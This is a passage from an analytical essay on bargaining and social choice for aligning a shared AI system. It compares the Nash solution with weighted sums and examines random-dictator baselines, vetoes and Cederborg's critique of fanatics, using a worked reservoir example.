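Economists have long doubted that any evidence could settle such a debate. Narens and Luce (1983) quoted William Stanley Jevons, a founder of modern utility theory, who saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with the amount in another, and they judged that progress since then had been modest. A water authority could convert everything into money, but a pound usually matters less to richer people, so the conversion favours whichever party can pay more.

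The authority may not need a precise rate, though. If it could defend the claim that a point for the town is worth between two and four points for the farmers, B would have the higher sum at every rate in that range. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions frameworks of this kind, which allow partial comparisons of welfare and go back to the economist Amartya Sen. The premise is most persuasive where even a rough range would be controversial, as between rival states or religions.

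### Harsanyi's theorem

The main theoretical argument for a sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the version that AI researchers use. It assumes that the preferences of every person and of the AI satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so that each acts as if maximising expected utility. It also assumes that whenever everyone prefers one option to another, so does the AI. The AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions, with the same weights for every outcome. Roughly, this is because the utility of a lottery, for each person and for the AI, is an average over its outcomes. A formula that calculates the AI's utility from the people's utilities alone must preserve these averages, so it has to be linear.

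The Nash solution violates the assumption that the AI maximises expected utility. In the variant of the reservoir example where B gives the farmers 5 instead of 6, the solver ranks a lottery between A and B above either policy alone. An expected-utility maximiser never does this, because the value it assigns to a lottery always lies between the values it assigns to the possible results.

A defender of Nash can reply that the lottery gives both parties a reasonable expectation before the draw, which no single result does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory, and that engineers can build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally. A solver that picks one policy and then stops fits that description. But if the draw selects A, applying the same rule again would call for another draw, so the parties have to treat the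 first one as binding.

Harsanyi's theorem also allows any positive value of *w*, so it allows A, B or C. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, because he thought an impartial chooser should imagine being equally likely to be anyone. That chooser has to compare being a farmer under A with being a townsperson under B, which is the comparison nobody knows how to make. The theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs, but davidad's solver accepts different world models from different stakeholders.

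### Normalising the scales

Another way to get weights is to put all the utility functions on a standard scale before adding them. *Range normalisation* gives each party's worst outcome a 0 and its best a 1. Over the three policies, the farmers' range is 12 and the town's is 6, so *w* is 2 and B has the highest weighted sum.

It is hard to decide which outcomes to include, and the decision can change the result even when the parties' preferences stay the same. If the bottom of the scale is the collapse of the dam, which was 50 points below manual operation for the farmers and 60 for the town, the ranges are 62 and 66, *w* falls to about 0.94, and A has the largest sum.

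*Variance normalisation* rescales the parties' utilities so that they are equally spread out, which requires a probability for every outcome. If A, B and C count equally, *w* is about 1.9. If training happened to produce many near-copies of C and each counted separately, *w* would be about 2.2. B has the highest sum either way, but the difference in *w* comes only from what the training software tends to produce.

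AI companies already use such a convention, usually without choosing it deliberately. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a chatbot's answers, and the company trains the chatbot to produce the kind they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a finding that pooling many people's comparisons in this way is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Each place in a ranking therefore counts the same for every voter. The 2026 survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* treats alignment as partly a problem of finding fair principles for combining people's different values.

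Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that the Borda count is badly vulnerable to near-copies of an option. In the reservoir example, A, B and C tie with two points each. If we add a copy of A that both parties like very slightly less, A wins. If we add a similar copy of C instead, C wins.

The Nash solution can also be seen as a normalisation. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, argued that the value of a game should be an outcome that is equitable and efficient under some rescaling of the players' utilities. For the reservoir, the weights of 1/6 and 1/5 from the logarithmic form give such a rescaling. Under them, B is equitable because it is worth 1 to each party, and efficient because no policy has a higher total.

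The Nash solution does imply an exchange rate between the parties' utilities, which it derives from the feasible set and the baseline. The premise should therefore be only that the parties need not agree on a rate in advance. They still have to agree on a baseline, but they don't have to decide which disasters belong on the scale, which is an advantage over range normalisation.

### Vital and trivial gains

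Scale invariance throws away information that most people think matters. Suppose an AI controls one lane of a tunnel. It can keep the lane clear for an ambulance, which will save a patient's life, or open it to traffic, which will shorten a commuter's journey by ten minutes. If the patient and the commuter do not agree, the lane stays shut. If the AI keeps the lane clear for the ambulance with probability *p* and otherwise opens it to traffic, the Nash product is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), whatever units the parties use. This is largest at *p* = 1/2, so the solver chooses between the two by a fair coin toss.

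Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a milder example. If one person's refusal to wear a mask would save that person some inconvenience but make someone else severely ill, we should intuitively give more weight to the preference against illness. They add that any such comparison needs a moral justification, which utility theory alone can't supply. That justification seems easy to give here, and a rule that treats the two preferences alike looks worse than one that relies on a rough but sensible comparison.

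One reply is that the safety specification would already rule out letting the patient die. This is plausible for deaths, but the people who write the specification would then be comparing the parties' utilities themselves, and many serious harms would fall below whatever limit they set.

A better reply is that the coin toss comes from bargaining over one issue at a time. Suppose the same solver also decides on a toll rebate. The commuter values the rebate at 9 and the open lane at 1, while the patient values the clear lane at 9 and the rebate at 1. Tossing a coin for each issue gives both parties an expected gain of 5, for a product of 25. Giving the lane to the patient and the rebate to the commuter gives each party 9, for a product of 81, so the solver chooses that. This choice depends on how strongly each party feels about one issue relative to the other, which requires no comparison between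 people. Shapley thought that bargaining by its nature tests how badly people want things, as it does here. The reply fails for a party that cares about only one trivial issue, because it has nothing better to trade for.

Parties can rarely settle every decision in one bargain, and the order in which policies become available can change the outcome. Suppose the verifier at first passes only an interim policy D, worth 8 to the farmers and 1 to the town. Both gain, so they adopt it. When the verifier later passes A, B and C, the parties bargain again with D as the baseline. The Nash solution is now a lottery that picks B with probability 0.43 and A otherwise, worth 9.4 to the farmers and about 2.2 to the town. If all four policies had arrived together, the solver would have picked B.

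Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, proved that a bargaining rule for two parties must equalise their gains on some scales of utility if it meets four conditions, one of which requires consistency across sequences of bargaining problems. Choosing those scales amounts to choosing an exchange rate between the parties' utilities. Coalitions that expect to renegotiate as new policies become available may therefore have a reason to accept an exchange rate after all.

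### What a ranking leaves out

The Nash solution needs no comparisons between parties, but it needs *cardinal* information about each party, which includes how far apart the party's options are in value as well as their order. *Ordinal* information is the order alone. If the farmers valued B at 3 instead of 6, they would still rank A first, B second and C last, but the Nash solution would become a lottery that picks B two-thirds of the time and A one-third of the time.

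*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the Nash solution changes even though neither party's ranking of the options does. Two parties choose a number *x* between 0 and 1. One wants 0 and has a cost of *x*², the other wants 1 and has a cost of (*x* − 1)², and each has a cost of 1 if they fail to agree. Both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give *x* = ½. Squaring the first party's cost gives *x*⁴, which ranks every option as before, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.6, farther from the 0 that party wants.

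Gupta and colleagues note that such distortions can arise by accident when software infers utilities from comparisons between options, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does. The elicitors in davidad's design would therefore have to ask people about lotteries and get meaningful answers.

A rule that used only each party's ranking of the options would avoid this. Such a rule is *ordinally invariant*, meaning it picks the same outcome after any change to the utility numbers that preserves each party's ranking. But when two parties choose from a continuous range of options, the only ordinally invariant rules let one party dictate the outcome or always return the baseline, and neither is acceptable. Shapley published this result in 1969, and Kıbrıs (2008) reports it in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*.

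For example, when two parties divide a quantity of water, the frontier is the line *x* + *y* = 1 and the baseline is (0, 0). We can replace the first party's utility *x* by *x*² and the second party's utility *y* by 1 − (1 − *y*)² without changing how either party ranks the divisions. The point (*x*, 1 − *x*) moves to (*x*², 1 − *x*²), which is also on the line, and the whole feasible set maps onto itself. Since the feasible set and baseline are unchanged, any rule must pick the same point in both problems. But ordinal invariance requires the chosen point to move with the transformation. The rule must therefore choose a point that the transformation leaves in place, and the only such points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

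There are more options with three parties. Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, studies the Shapley-Shubik rule, an ordinally invariant rule for three parties. When the parties divide one unit, the rule starts from a provisional claim of ½ each, which is what two parties could each have if the third got nothing. The next claim is ¼, which is what two parties could each have if the third took ½. Each later claim is the average of the previous two, and the claims converge to ⅓. Vidal-Puga (2015), in *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule*, found a bargaining game, built from offers between pairs of players, that leads to the same rule when the players have more time to agree. But Kıbrıs notes that no ordinally invariant rule satisfies all three of Nash's other axioms.

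Shapley's result also doesn't apply to a fixed list of policies without lotteries. Kıbrıs's 2008 survey reports that many ordinally invariant rules exist for a finite number of alternatives, and Radzvilas (2017) proposes one for two or more players in *Relative Benefit Equilibrating Bargaining Solution*. But a rule that counts positions in a ranking would share the Borda count's weakness to near-copies, and training is likely to produce many of them.

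Gupta and colleagues instead use information about the decision itself. Their mediator starts from some setting and asks each party which direction it would most like to move in. It multiplies each direction by the party's distance from its favourite setting, adds the results, takes a small step in the direction of the sum and repeats. In the example with *x*, the weighted directions cancel at ½. Squaring a cost doesn't change this, because each party's favourite setting and preferred direction stay the same. Without the distances, the directions would cancel everywhere and the process would stop wherever it began.

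The method provably treats parties symmetrically and reaches a point that meets a basic condition for Pareto optimality. The proof that it always converges assumes smooth, strongly convex costs, which roughly means that each party's cost rises more and more steeply away from a single favourite point. The mediator can estimate the directions from yes-or-no questions alone. In simulated stock portfolios with ten investors, the estimates improved with more questions, and more questions were needed as the number of stocks grew.

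For a guaranteed-safe design, the method avoids comparing utilities but relies on distances between decisions, which depend on an arbitrary choice of how engineers describe those decisions. If they recorded *x*² instead of *x* in the example, the balance point would be at *x* ≈ 0.71. For an AI's policy, the natural description might be millions of network parameters, and two networks with very different parameters can behave identically. The method also ignores the baseline, so it doesn't guarantee that each party ends up better off than without a deal. It suits problems such as dividing a fund between stocks, where the coordinates already mean something to everyone.

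### Exaggeration and its limits

Scale invariance also removes any reason for a party to inflate all its utilities by the same factor. This is a good argument for it, because such exaggeration is easy and hard to check.

A party can still benefit from misreporting the *curvature* of its utility function, meaning how intermediate options compare with the extremes. Suppose the farmers value B at 6 but claim to value it at 3. The solver then runs the lottery described above, with A one-third of the time. By their true preferences, the farmers get 8 instead of 6, and the town gets about 3.3 instead of 5. The farmers do best by claiming a value just above 2, which gives them almost 8.4 and the town about 3. If they claimed less than 2, a lottery between A and C would be better for both parties than B by the reported values. The solver would then toss a coin between A and C, and the farmers would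 get only 6.

The town has less to gain from lying. If it claimed to value B at 2, the solver would again toss a coin between A and C, and the town would get 3 instead of 5.

The farmers' lie makes them look more willing to gamble than they are. The survey by Kıbrıs illustrates the same effect with an imaginary negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country that wants a high tariff on imports from the Union. If both sides report being neutral about risk, the Nash solution is a tariff of one half. If the candidate reports an aversion to risk, the tariff falls to a third. Doubling the Union's reported utilities has no effect. Kıbrıs also reports a 1979 theorem by Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian. If everyone knows each party's ranking, each party's best strategy, whatever the others do, is to report the least risk-averse utility function consistent with that ranking. When the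 parties are dividing a single good, they end up with equal shares.

When rankings are private too, no single lie is best in all circumstances. In 1981 Joel Sobel studied a large class of rules for dividing goods between two parties. He showed that when both parties report linear utilities, the stable outcomes closely match those of a market in which they start with equal shares and trade according to their true preferences. Trading from equal shares is a reasonable standard of fairness, so lying need not make the result unfair. But the theorem is about dividing goods, and choosing a policy for an AI may not be that kind of problem.

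Other methods of combining preferences can also be manipulated. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks an AI's answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to what this evaluator wants. The median stays at 6, and no misreport can move it closer to 3. The median prevents this manipulation when many people rate on a single scale and each wants a result close to their own ideal, but it doesn't help with two groups and several dimensions of policy.

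A guaranteed-safe design could check the utilities that parties report against their behaviour. For example, a town that has paid for reserve pumps or a farm that buys drought insurance has revealed something about its attitude to risk. But this evidence would be patchy, and parties that expected an audit could change their behaviour in advance. The premise therefore supports only the modest claim that scale invariance stops the crudest form of exaggeration, where a party multiplies all its reported utilities by a constant.

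### Whether preferences are the right input

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor foundation for deciding what AI systems should do, because people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and change them with circumstances. This objection applies to both the Nash solution and the utilitarian sum. For example, a town that has lived with rationing for twenty years may have stopped wanting gardens. Its low score for extra water would then reflect the rationing as well as its interests, and no rescaling could correct for that.

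People may also have no settled preference between some options. If the town's reasons for B concern its children's health and its reasons for C concern the survival of a wetland, it may be unable to say what chance of getting C would be as good as getting B for certain. Giving the town a utility function would then mean making up an answer. This matters little in the reservoir example, because the Nash solution is B whenever the town's value for B is between 3 and 6. But a small difference in other values, such as the farmers' value for B, could change the policy.

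Finally, people's answers depend on which question they are asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but also agree on reflection that copyright holders should have a veto.

Their alternative is to align each AI system with norms that its stakeholders have negotiated for its particular role, and to justify those norms on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. They regard bargaining and social contract theory as more politically feasible than maximising humanity's combined preferences, because people will probably never agree on one scale for ranking all consequences. This supports the first premise, but it also makes the parties' reasons part of the process, and a Nash product doesn't include them.

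The two approaches could be combined, with stakeholders negotiating the specification through argument and a solver choosing among the policies that satisfy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept numerical scores in narrow settings, such as planning a journey, where people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Running a reservoir is probably similar enough to count. davidad's top-level policy, which might govern a coalition's most powerful AI for decades, is much harder to treat this way. A utility function for it would have to settle questions that the parties themselves may never have settled.

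## The veto and the baseline it is measured from

The second premise in the case for Nash gives each party a veto against losses. The value of this veto depends on what it covers and on the outcome without a deal, and that outcome is not obvious for a shared AI system.

### Two kinds of protection

Part of the protection is a constraint that makes the solver discard every point where some party falls below the baseline. Any rule can include it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions already do, and an engineer could add it to the utilitarian sum by maximising the total only among policies that leave nobody worse off than the baseline. For the reservoir, the constrained sum still selects policy A, with a total of 12. The town gains nothing, but the constraint allows this because the town would also gain nothing under manual operation.

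The rest of the protection comes from multiplying the parties' gains rather than adding them. Suppose the solver starts from A and considers a lottery that picks B one time in a hundred and A otherwise. The farmers' gain falls from 12 to 11.94 and the town's rises from 0 to 0.05. The total drops to 11.99, but the product rises from zero to about 0.6. The Nash solution therefore gives every party a gain whenever some single policy or lottery would do so.

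The proof of Nash's theorem shows that each of *n* parties gets at least 1/*n* of the most it could gain without pushing another party below the baseline. If gains are rescaled so that the Nash solution gives each party 1, the gains at any feasible point add up to at most *n*. With two parties, a policy that leaves the town no worse off than the baseline therefore can't give the farmers more than twice what the Nash solution gives them. The farmers get exactly half of their maximum, 6 out of 12, and the town gets 5 out of 6.

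The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution guarantees the same minimum, so the steepness of the Nash product is only one way to secure it. The minimum also shrinks as the coalition grows, and with a thousand parties, each can count on only a thousandth of its best outcome.

### Expected and realised losses

The veto applies to expected utility. Suppose training produces another policy, G, that keeps the reservoir very full. Usually this leaves more water for everybody, and G is then worth 10 to the farmers and 8 to the town. But the dam has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, in which case the farmers lose 50 points and the town loses 60, as in the earlier example. The farmers' expected gain is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, and the town's is 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 60 = 7.32. Both are positive, so G passes the veto. Its Nash product is about 69, compared with 30 for B, so the solver picks G.

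The veto alone would allow a chance of collapse of up to almost 12 per cent, the point at which the town's expected gain reaches zero. The Nash product is still higher for G than for B whenever that chance is below about 5 per cent.

If the numbers really describe what the parties want, the parties would take this gamble themselves, so stopping them needs a justification. One reason to stop them is that people who live below the dam may not be parties. Another is that the numbers for disasters are probably the least reliable the elicitors collect, since few people have made a choice that would reveal how they weigh a dam collapse against a better harvest. The 1 per cent is also only an estimate.

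The specification therefore has to exclude G before the solver runs. A limit of one overflow in ten thousand years does that. Giving the collapse a huge negative utility would be a poor substitute, because manual operation also carries some risk of collapse. As the penalty grew, water would matter less and less to the solver's choice, and the solver would eventually pick the policy least likely to fail, even if the difference was tiny.

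*A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* gives a related reason for treating safety as a threshold. davidad proposed a score that depends only on whether a catastrophe ever occurs, and a cap on the system's target probability of avoiding one, at a reasonable figure such as 98 per cent. Without a cap, a system in an uncertain world can always make success a little more likely by gaining more power. All policies that reach the capped target count as equally safe, so safety plays no part in the bargaining over which of them to choose.

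A lottery between policies can hide a loss, as G does. Suppose training also produces policy H, which drains the town's reserve to irrigate extra land. H is worth 13 to the farmers and −20 to the town. A lottery that picks H one time in five and B otherwise gives the town an expected gain of 4 − 4 = 0, so it passes the veto even though the town has a one in five chance of running dry. The solver could require every policy in a lottery to pass the veto separately. A, B and C would all remain available, since each passes on its own.

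Even then, a single good policy will have bad years. Dalrymple's suggested limit on the probability of harming someone whom inaction would not have harmed applies to realised losses. It is closer to what most people would call a veto than Nash's constraint is, and it would belong in the specification, where the choice of bargaining rule would not affect it.

### Three baselines for the reservoir

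So far the baseline has been manual operation, and the Nash solution has been B. Below, the solver measures the gains it multiplies from a different point, but the utilities shown are still relative to manual operation. For example, (6, 5) always means that the farmers are 6 points better off and the town is 5 points better off than with no AI.

davidad's own choice was the random-dictator baseline. In its limited form, the lottery picks a party, and that party chooses any policy that leaves nobody worse off than manual operation. The farmers would choose A and the town would choose C, so the baseline is (6, 3). A lottery that picks B with probability *p* and A otherwise now has gains of 6 − 6*p* and 5*p* − 3. Their product is largest at *p* = 0.8, which gives the farmers 7.2 and the town 4. Policy B on its own has a product of zero, because it gives the farmers 6 and the baseline already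 did.

The unlimited form lets the chosen party pick any policy. If H is available, the farmers choose it, since it gives them 13 rather than 12. The baseline becomes halfway between H and C, which is (6.5, −7). The farmers can now veto B, because it gives them 6, less than their baseline of 6.5. Policy A's gains over the baseline have a product of 5.5 × 7 = 38.5, the highest of any policy or lottery, so the solver picks A and the town gains nothing. The town loses its whole gain because H is on the list, even though nobody ever carries H out and the farmers need not have meant it as a threat.

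If the specification excludes H, the farmers' best choice is A again, and the result returns to (7.2, 4). But the specification may still allow milder policies. Suppose policy L cuts the town's supply a little in August and is worth 12.5 to the farmers and −2 to the town. An unlimited dictator from the farming side would choose L, the baseline would be (6.25, 2), and the town would end up with about 3.4 instead of 4.

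| Baseline | Its value to the farmers and the town | What the solver picks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | 0 and 0 | B | 6 and 5 |
| Random dictator, limited to policies that leave nobody worse off | 6 and 3 | B with probability 0.8, otherwise A | 7.2 and 4 |
| Random dictator, any policy, with H available | 6.5 and −7 | A | 12 and 0 |
| Random dictator, any policy, with H excluded and L available | 6.25 and 2 | B with probability 0.68, otherwise A | 7.9 and 3.4 |

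Large threats can cancel the town's gain and even leave it worse off than under manual operation. Suppose H cost the town 100 points instead of 20, and L was also available. The baseline would be (6.5, −47). Policy A would have a product of 5.5 × 47 = 258.5, and L would have 6 × 45 = 270, so the solver would deploy L. The town's veto would not prevent this, because it would only block policies that leave the town below −47.

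The table also shows that the limited random dictator gives the town no extra security. B gives (6, 5) and the lottery (6, 3), so neither party does worse under B. With two parties, whenever each dictator's choice would leave the other with no gain, the lottery is worth half of each party's best outcome, and the Nash solution measured from manual operation guarantees at least that. Moving the baseline to the lottery only redistributes, here taking 1 point from the town and giving the farmers 1.2. The farmers would therefore argue for the random dictator and the town for manual operation.

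### The dispute over the random dictator

Thomas Cederborg, the commenter who objected to davidad's baseline in April 2024, had made the argument the year before about a different proposal. His *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* examines coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. A 2016 version gives every person a delegate in an imaginary parliament. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance proportional to its votes, although the lottery never takes place, so they bargain from a random-dictator baseline.

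Nick Bostrom originally suggested the parliament in 2009 for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right, with delegates representing the theories. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies bargaining theory to the same problem. A random dictator is fairly harmless in that setting, because one person is unlikely to take seriously a theory that recommends the worst possible result by every other theory's standards, and a theory that loses the bargain does not suffer.

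Cederborg imagined a tiny number of fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want a powerful AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. If the lottery might pick a fanatic, the other delegates will accept a terrible bargain to avoid that chance. They may all vote for a lesser punishment, which in his account can be arbitrarily bad as long as the AI could come up with something far worse.

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note that readers of Cederborg's post have quoted, and gave a numerical example. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99 per cent agree about what heaven is, their baseline under a random dictator is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. Everyone else would then accept a bargain in which the 1 per cent take the entire future for their own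 purposes in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky called this more than sufficient reason not to use a random dictator as the baseline.

The arithmetic correctly shows that the veto no longer protects the 99 per cent from anything short of harm. But the Nash solution would not necessarily give the hostile 1 per cent the whole future, because it must also maximise the Nash product. Suppose the hostile 1 per cent value having the whole future as much as they value creating hell. If every individual is a separate party, the Nash solution gives them 2 per cent of the future, compared with 1 per cent if they could not threaten hell. If they bargained as one party and everyone else as another, they would get 51 per cent, so the result depends heavily on how the designers count parties.

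Cederborg's fanatics are harder to satisfy, because they want others punished and have no use for resources. Suppose again that they make up 1 per cent of the parties, and that they value the lesser punishment almost as much as the greatest one. If the greatest punishment is a thousand times as bad for its victims as the lesser one, the Nash solution is a lottery with an 11 per cent chance of the lesser punishment and an 89 per cent chance of the future everyone else wants. If the greatest punishment is ten thousand times as bad, the Nash solution imposes the lesser one with certainty.

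In this model, the ratio needed for certainty is one divided by the square of the fanatics' share. If one person in a million is a fanatic, the threat must be a trillion times worse than the lesser punishment. So the product protects people against rare fanatics as long as there is some limit to how bad an outcome can be on the victims' scale. Cederborg assumes that a clever AI could always find something far worse, and if that is right, the protection fails however rare the fanatics are. A designer who relied on the limit would be making an untested assumption about the worst experience an advanced AI could produce.

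davidad replied that the objection misread his baseline. The random dictator, he wrote, does not dictate everything but only "which Pareto improvement is chosen", and an improvement has to leave each person at least as well off as in a world with no superintelligence. Hurting heretics makes the heretics worse off than that, so no dictator could choose it.

This answers the original objection. In the reservoir example, this is the second row of the table, where the farmers can choose A but not H or L. It also means that davidad's design has two baselines. A world without superintelligence determines which policies are eligible, and the limited lottery determines how the gains are divided. His list had mentioned only the second. He did not explain why the design needs the lottery once the first baseline is in place, and the reservoir example suggests that the lottery adds less than it seems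 to.

### When nobody can gain

Cederborg accepted that the clarified proposal was importantly different, but argued that it could leave no policies at all. Some people consider punishing heretics a moral duty and would object to any AI that neglected it, however well the AI treated them personally. Cederborg imagined two such people, Gregg and Jeff, who define heretics differently, so that every person is a heretic to at least one of them. Any policy that improves anybody's life is then worse than no AI for Gregg or Jeff, so no Pareto improvement exists.

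Ordinary hostility doesn't have this effect. Suppose the farmers lose *c*₁ points of utility for every point of benefit the town gets from its water, and the town loses *c*₂ points for every point the farmers get. A policy that gives the farmers *x* points of benefit and the town *y* leaves both ahead only if *x* > *c*₁*y* and *y* > *c*₂*x*, which requires *c*₁ × *c*₂ < 1. (Rescaling either party's utilities changes *c*₁ and *c*₂ but not their product.) If each party loses half a point for every point the other gets, B is still worth 3.5 to the farmers and 2 to the town. If each loses a full point, every policy that leaves one ahead leaves the other behind.

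Cederborg acknowledged that Gregg and Jeff are extreme cases, because it must be impossible to win them over even with more influence over the far future. But he pointed out that a population of billions needs to contain only two such people.

How much this threatens davidad's design depends on whether the design could represent such a person. The elicitors give each party a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which can't represent an absolute refusal, because anyone it describes will accept a small enough chance of a very bad outcome in return for a nearly certain improvement. The software would therefore have to give Gregg's objection a finite number. There might then be a payment that satisfies him according to the model, but only because the model misdescribes him. Even if a finite number were accurate, it might be larger than anything the available policies could offer him.

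It also depends on who the parties are, which davidad did not settle. If the town is one party, Gregg is one voice among 40,000 in deciding what the town wants, and he can't block anything alone. But his neighbours can't either, so the council could support a policy that is good for the town on average and ruinous for one street. The people Gregg would like to hurt would then have to rely on other safeguards. If every resident has a veto, Gregg has one too. I can see no way around this choice in Nash's framework, which treats all parties alike regardless of their reasons.

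<br>

Moving the baseline doesn't help much either. Gregg objects to the existence of a neglectful AI, so the designers could measure gains from a world in which the AI exists but does nothing. His complaint would then apply to the baseline as much as to any policy. But someone else might hold that an idle machine decides nothing and object only once it acts, and the new baseline would not remove that objection.

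Deadlock doesn't require hatred. Suppose a ruined chapel lies under the reservoir. One resident believes that whoever controls the water has an absolute duty to uncover the chapel, and another believes the duty is to keep it submerged. Each would rather have no AI than one that fails in this duty. Either demand would be easy to meet alone, and neither harms anyone, but no policy can meet both, so at least one resident would veto any policy.

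When no policy passes, the solver returns the baseline, and the designers will be tempted to relax the rules. Cederborg warned about one way of doing this, which is to drop the parties who block a bargain. Suppose the only parties left are Bob, who wants half of all people punished as heretics, and Dave, an altruist who cares about people's average quality of life. The only policies that suit both make life much better for the other half and much worse for the heretics, who have no veto because they are not parties. Dropping parties is therefore safe only if the designers drop people like Bob and keep the people he wants to hurt.

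### Preferences about other people

Cederborg's remedy is to limit which preferences the AI counts. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he proposed that the AI should count a preference about Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence, only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI counting it. The same rule applies to everyone. Under davidad's list, he stated the general principle that each person should have meaningful influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts. He called this necessary for safety but far from sufficient, and he admitted that many borderline cases would be arbitrary.

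In davidad's design, the rule would filter the utility functions before the solver runs. It handles the resentment between the farmers and the town well, because both *c*₁ and *c*₂ become zero and B is worth 6 and 5 again.

The filter does nothing about policy H. The farmers want H for the water and have no wish to see the town go dry, so there is no preference about the town for the filter to remove. With an unlimited dictator, the town would still end up with nothing. Indifference can be as dangerous as malice when one party chooses for both. Either davidad's limit on the dictator or a specification that excludes H handles indifference.

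Gregg is a harder test for Cederborg's rule. Cederborg thought that adding it to davidad's proposal would remove the problem of people like Gregg, but Gregg can say that his objection is about the AI failing in a duty, not about Steve. The filter would have to go by whose treatment the duty concerns, however Gregg words his objection. That seems feasible for Gregg, but the rule would leave the two residents with views about the chapel deadlocked, because their demands concern no living person.

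The filter also weakens davidad's case. He wanted people to be better off by their own preferences, and a filtered bargain can leave Gregg worse off by his. Somebody has to decide that Gregg's preference doesn't count, which is the kind of moral judgement the first premise was supposed to avoid. That judgement is easier to defend than an exchange rate between farmers and townspeople, because Gregg has a claim to a good life for himself but a much weaker claim to decide that Steve should have a bad one.

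Readers of Cederborg's post have since argued about whether the problem will ever arise. One reader thought that designers could exclude fanatics. He conceded that excluding people usually makes agreement harder and can lead to war over whose values the AI should serve, but he judged fanatics unpopular enough for their exclusion to work. He also doubted that fanatics matter much, because true fanatics are rare and because minds designed for welfare might be capable of roughly as much happiness as suffering. Cederborg replied that even if religion were removed from the population, the parliament would still give the most extra influence to whoever was most determined to hurt others.

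Both are partly right about the Nash solution. When each person is a party, a threat is weaker if few people make it, and weaker still if hell is only as bad as heaven is good. In Yudkowsky's example, that symmetry would give the other 99 per cent a baseline of 0.98, and the hostile 1 per cent could extract almost nothing. But rarity offers no protection against a veto, since one person who refuses to compromise can block a bargain among eight billion. A veto measured from a world without AI therefore gives power to the most stubborn people, whereas the random dictator gives it to the most malicious.

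Alignment researchers have discussed another approach, called "denosing", in which the solver bargains twice. In the first round, it scores each outcome for a person as if everyone else's experiences were already exactly what that person would like. A wish to see a neighbour suffer then gives no reason to prefer one outcome over another. The result becomes the baseline for a second round, in which all preferences count in full. The second round always has at least one acceptable outcome, the result of the first. However, Gregg loses his veto over the AI's existence. The method also needs a clear line between a person's own experiences and other people's, and that line is hard to draw for a fanatic who wants to watch others being punished.

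### What happens without a deal

In Nash's own example, the baseline is what each player has if they don't trade: Bill has his book and Jack has his pen. Game theorists can often find a baseline by working out what each player could secure regardless of what the others did, but this requires a list of each player's possible moves. People who share an AI system don't have such a list, because the AI makes the moves, and what anyone can do without it depends on law, money and force.

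Other baselines look natural for particular problems. If the parties are dividing a resource, the baseline could be an equal split. For the reservoir, an equal split is policy B, which is already on the frontier. The parties would have nothing left to bargain over, and the choice would rest entirely on the idea that an equal split of water is fair.

If the likely alternative to a safe AI is an unsafe one that kills everybody, the baseline could be everybody's death. The veto would then guarantee each party only something better than death. So low a baseline also weakens the product's protection against leaving a party with almost no gain. In the welfare-function example, gains were measured from the collapse of the dam, so no party's gain was near zero. The product therefore behaved almost like a weighted sum with fixed weights, which is why it selected A and left the town with nothing beyond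 manual operation.

davidad's choice in the exchange, a world without superintelligence, is less bleak and easier to connect to the rest of his design. His list already proposes to penalise policies for pushing the world away from a status quo in which no powerful AI systems take any actions. A world model that can describe this status quo can also estimate what it is worth to each party, though an error in the estimate would shift the veto with it.

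The baseline may not be what would happen without a deal. If the coalition davidad hoped for failed to form, the result could be a race to build powerful AI, which the strongest parties would have some chance of winning. A reader of Cederborg's post wrote that negotiations only work while the likely result beats each side's alternatives, and that strong parties' alternatives include coercion.

Suppose the farmers in the reservoir example own the land upstream and could divert the river, which would be worth 7 to them and −1 to the town. With diversion as the baseline, the Nash solution is a lottery between A and B worth 10.1 to the farmers and 1.6 to the town. The farmers have a reason to sign this bargain, but not to sign B, which is worth less to them than diverting the river. Strong parties may refuse to join if the baseline ignores what they can do without an agreement, but counting it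 gives them a better deal because of their strength, which raises a separate question about fairness.

davidad's two aims therefore pull in different directions. Recruiting rivals requires a baseline that describes what they could really do alone. An obligation to all citizens suggests a baseline that nobody can improve by being dangerous. In his reply to Cederborg he chose the second kind, which leaves the rivals' fear of catastrophe as their main reason to join.

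### Holdouts

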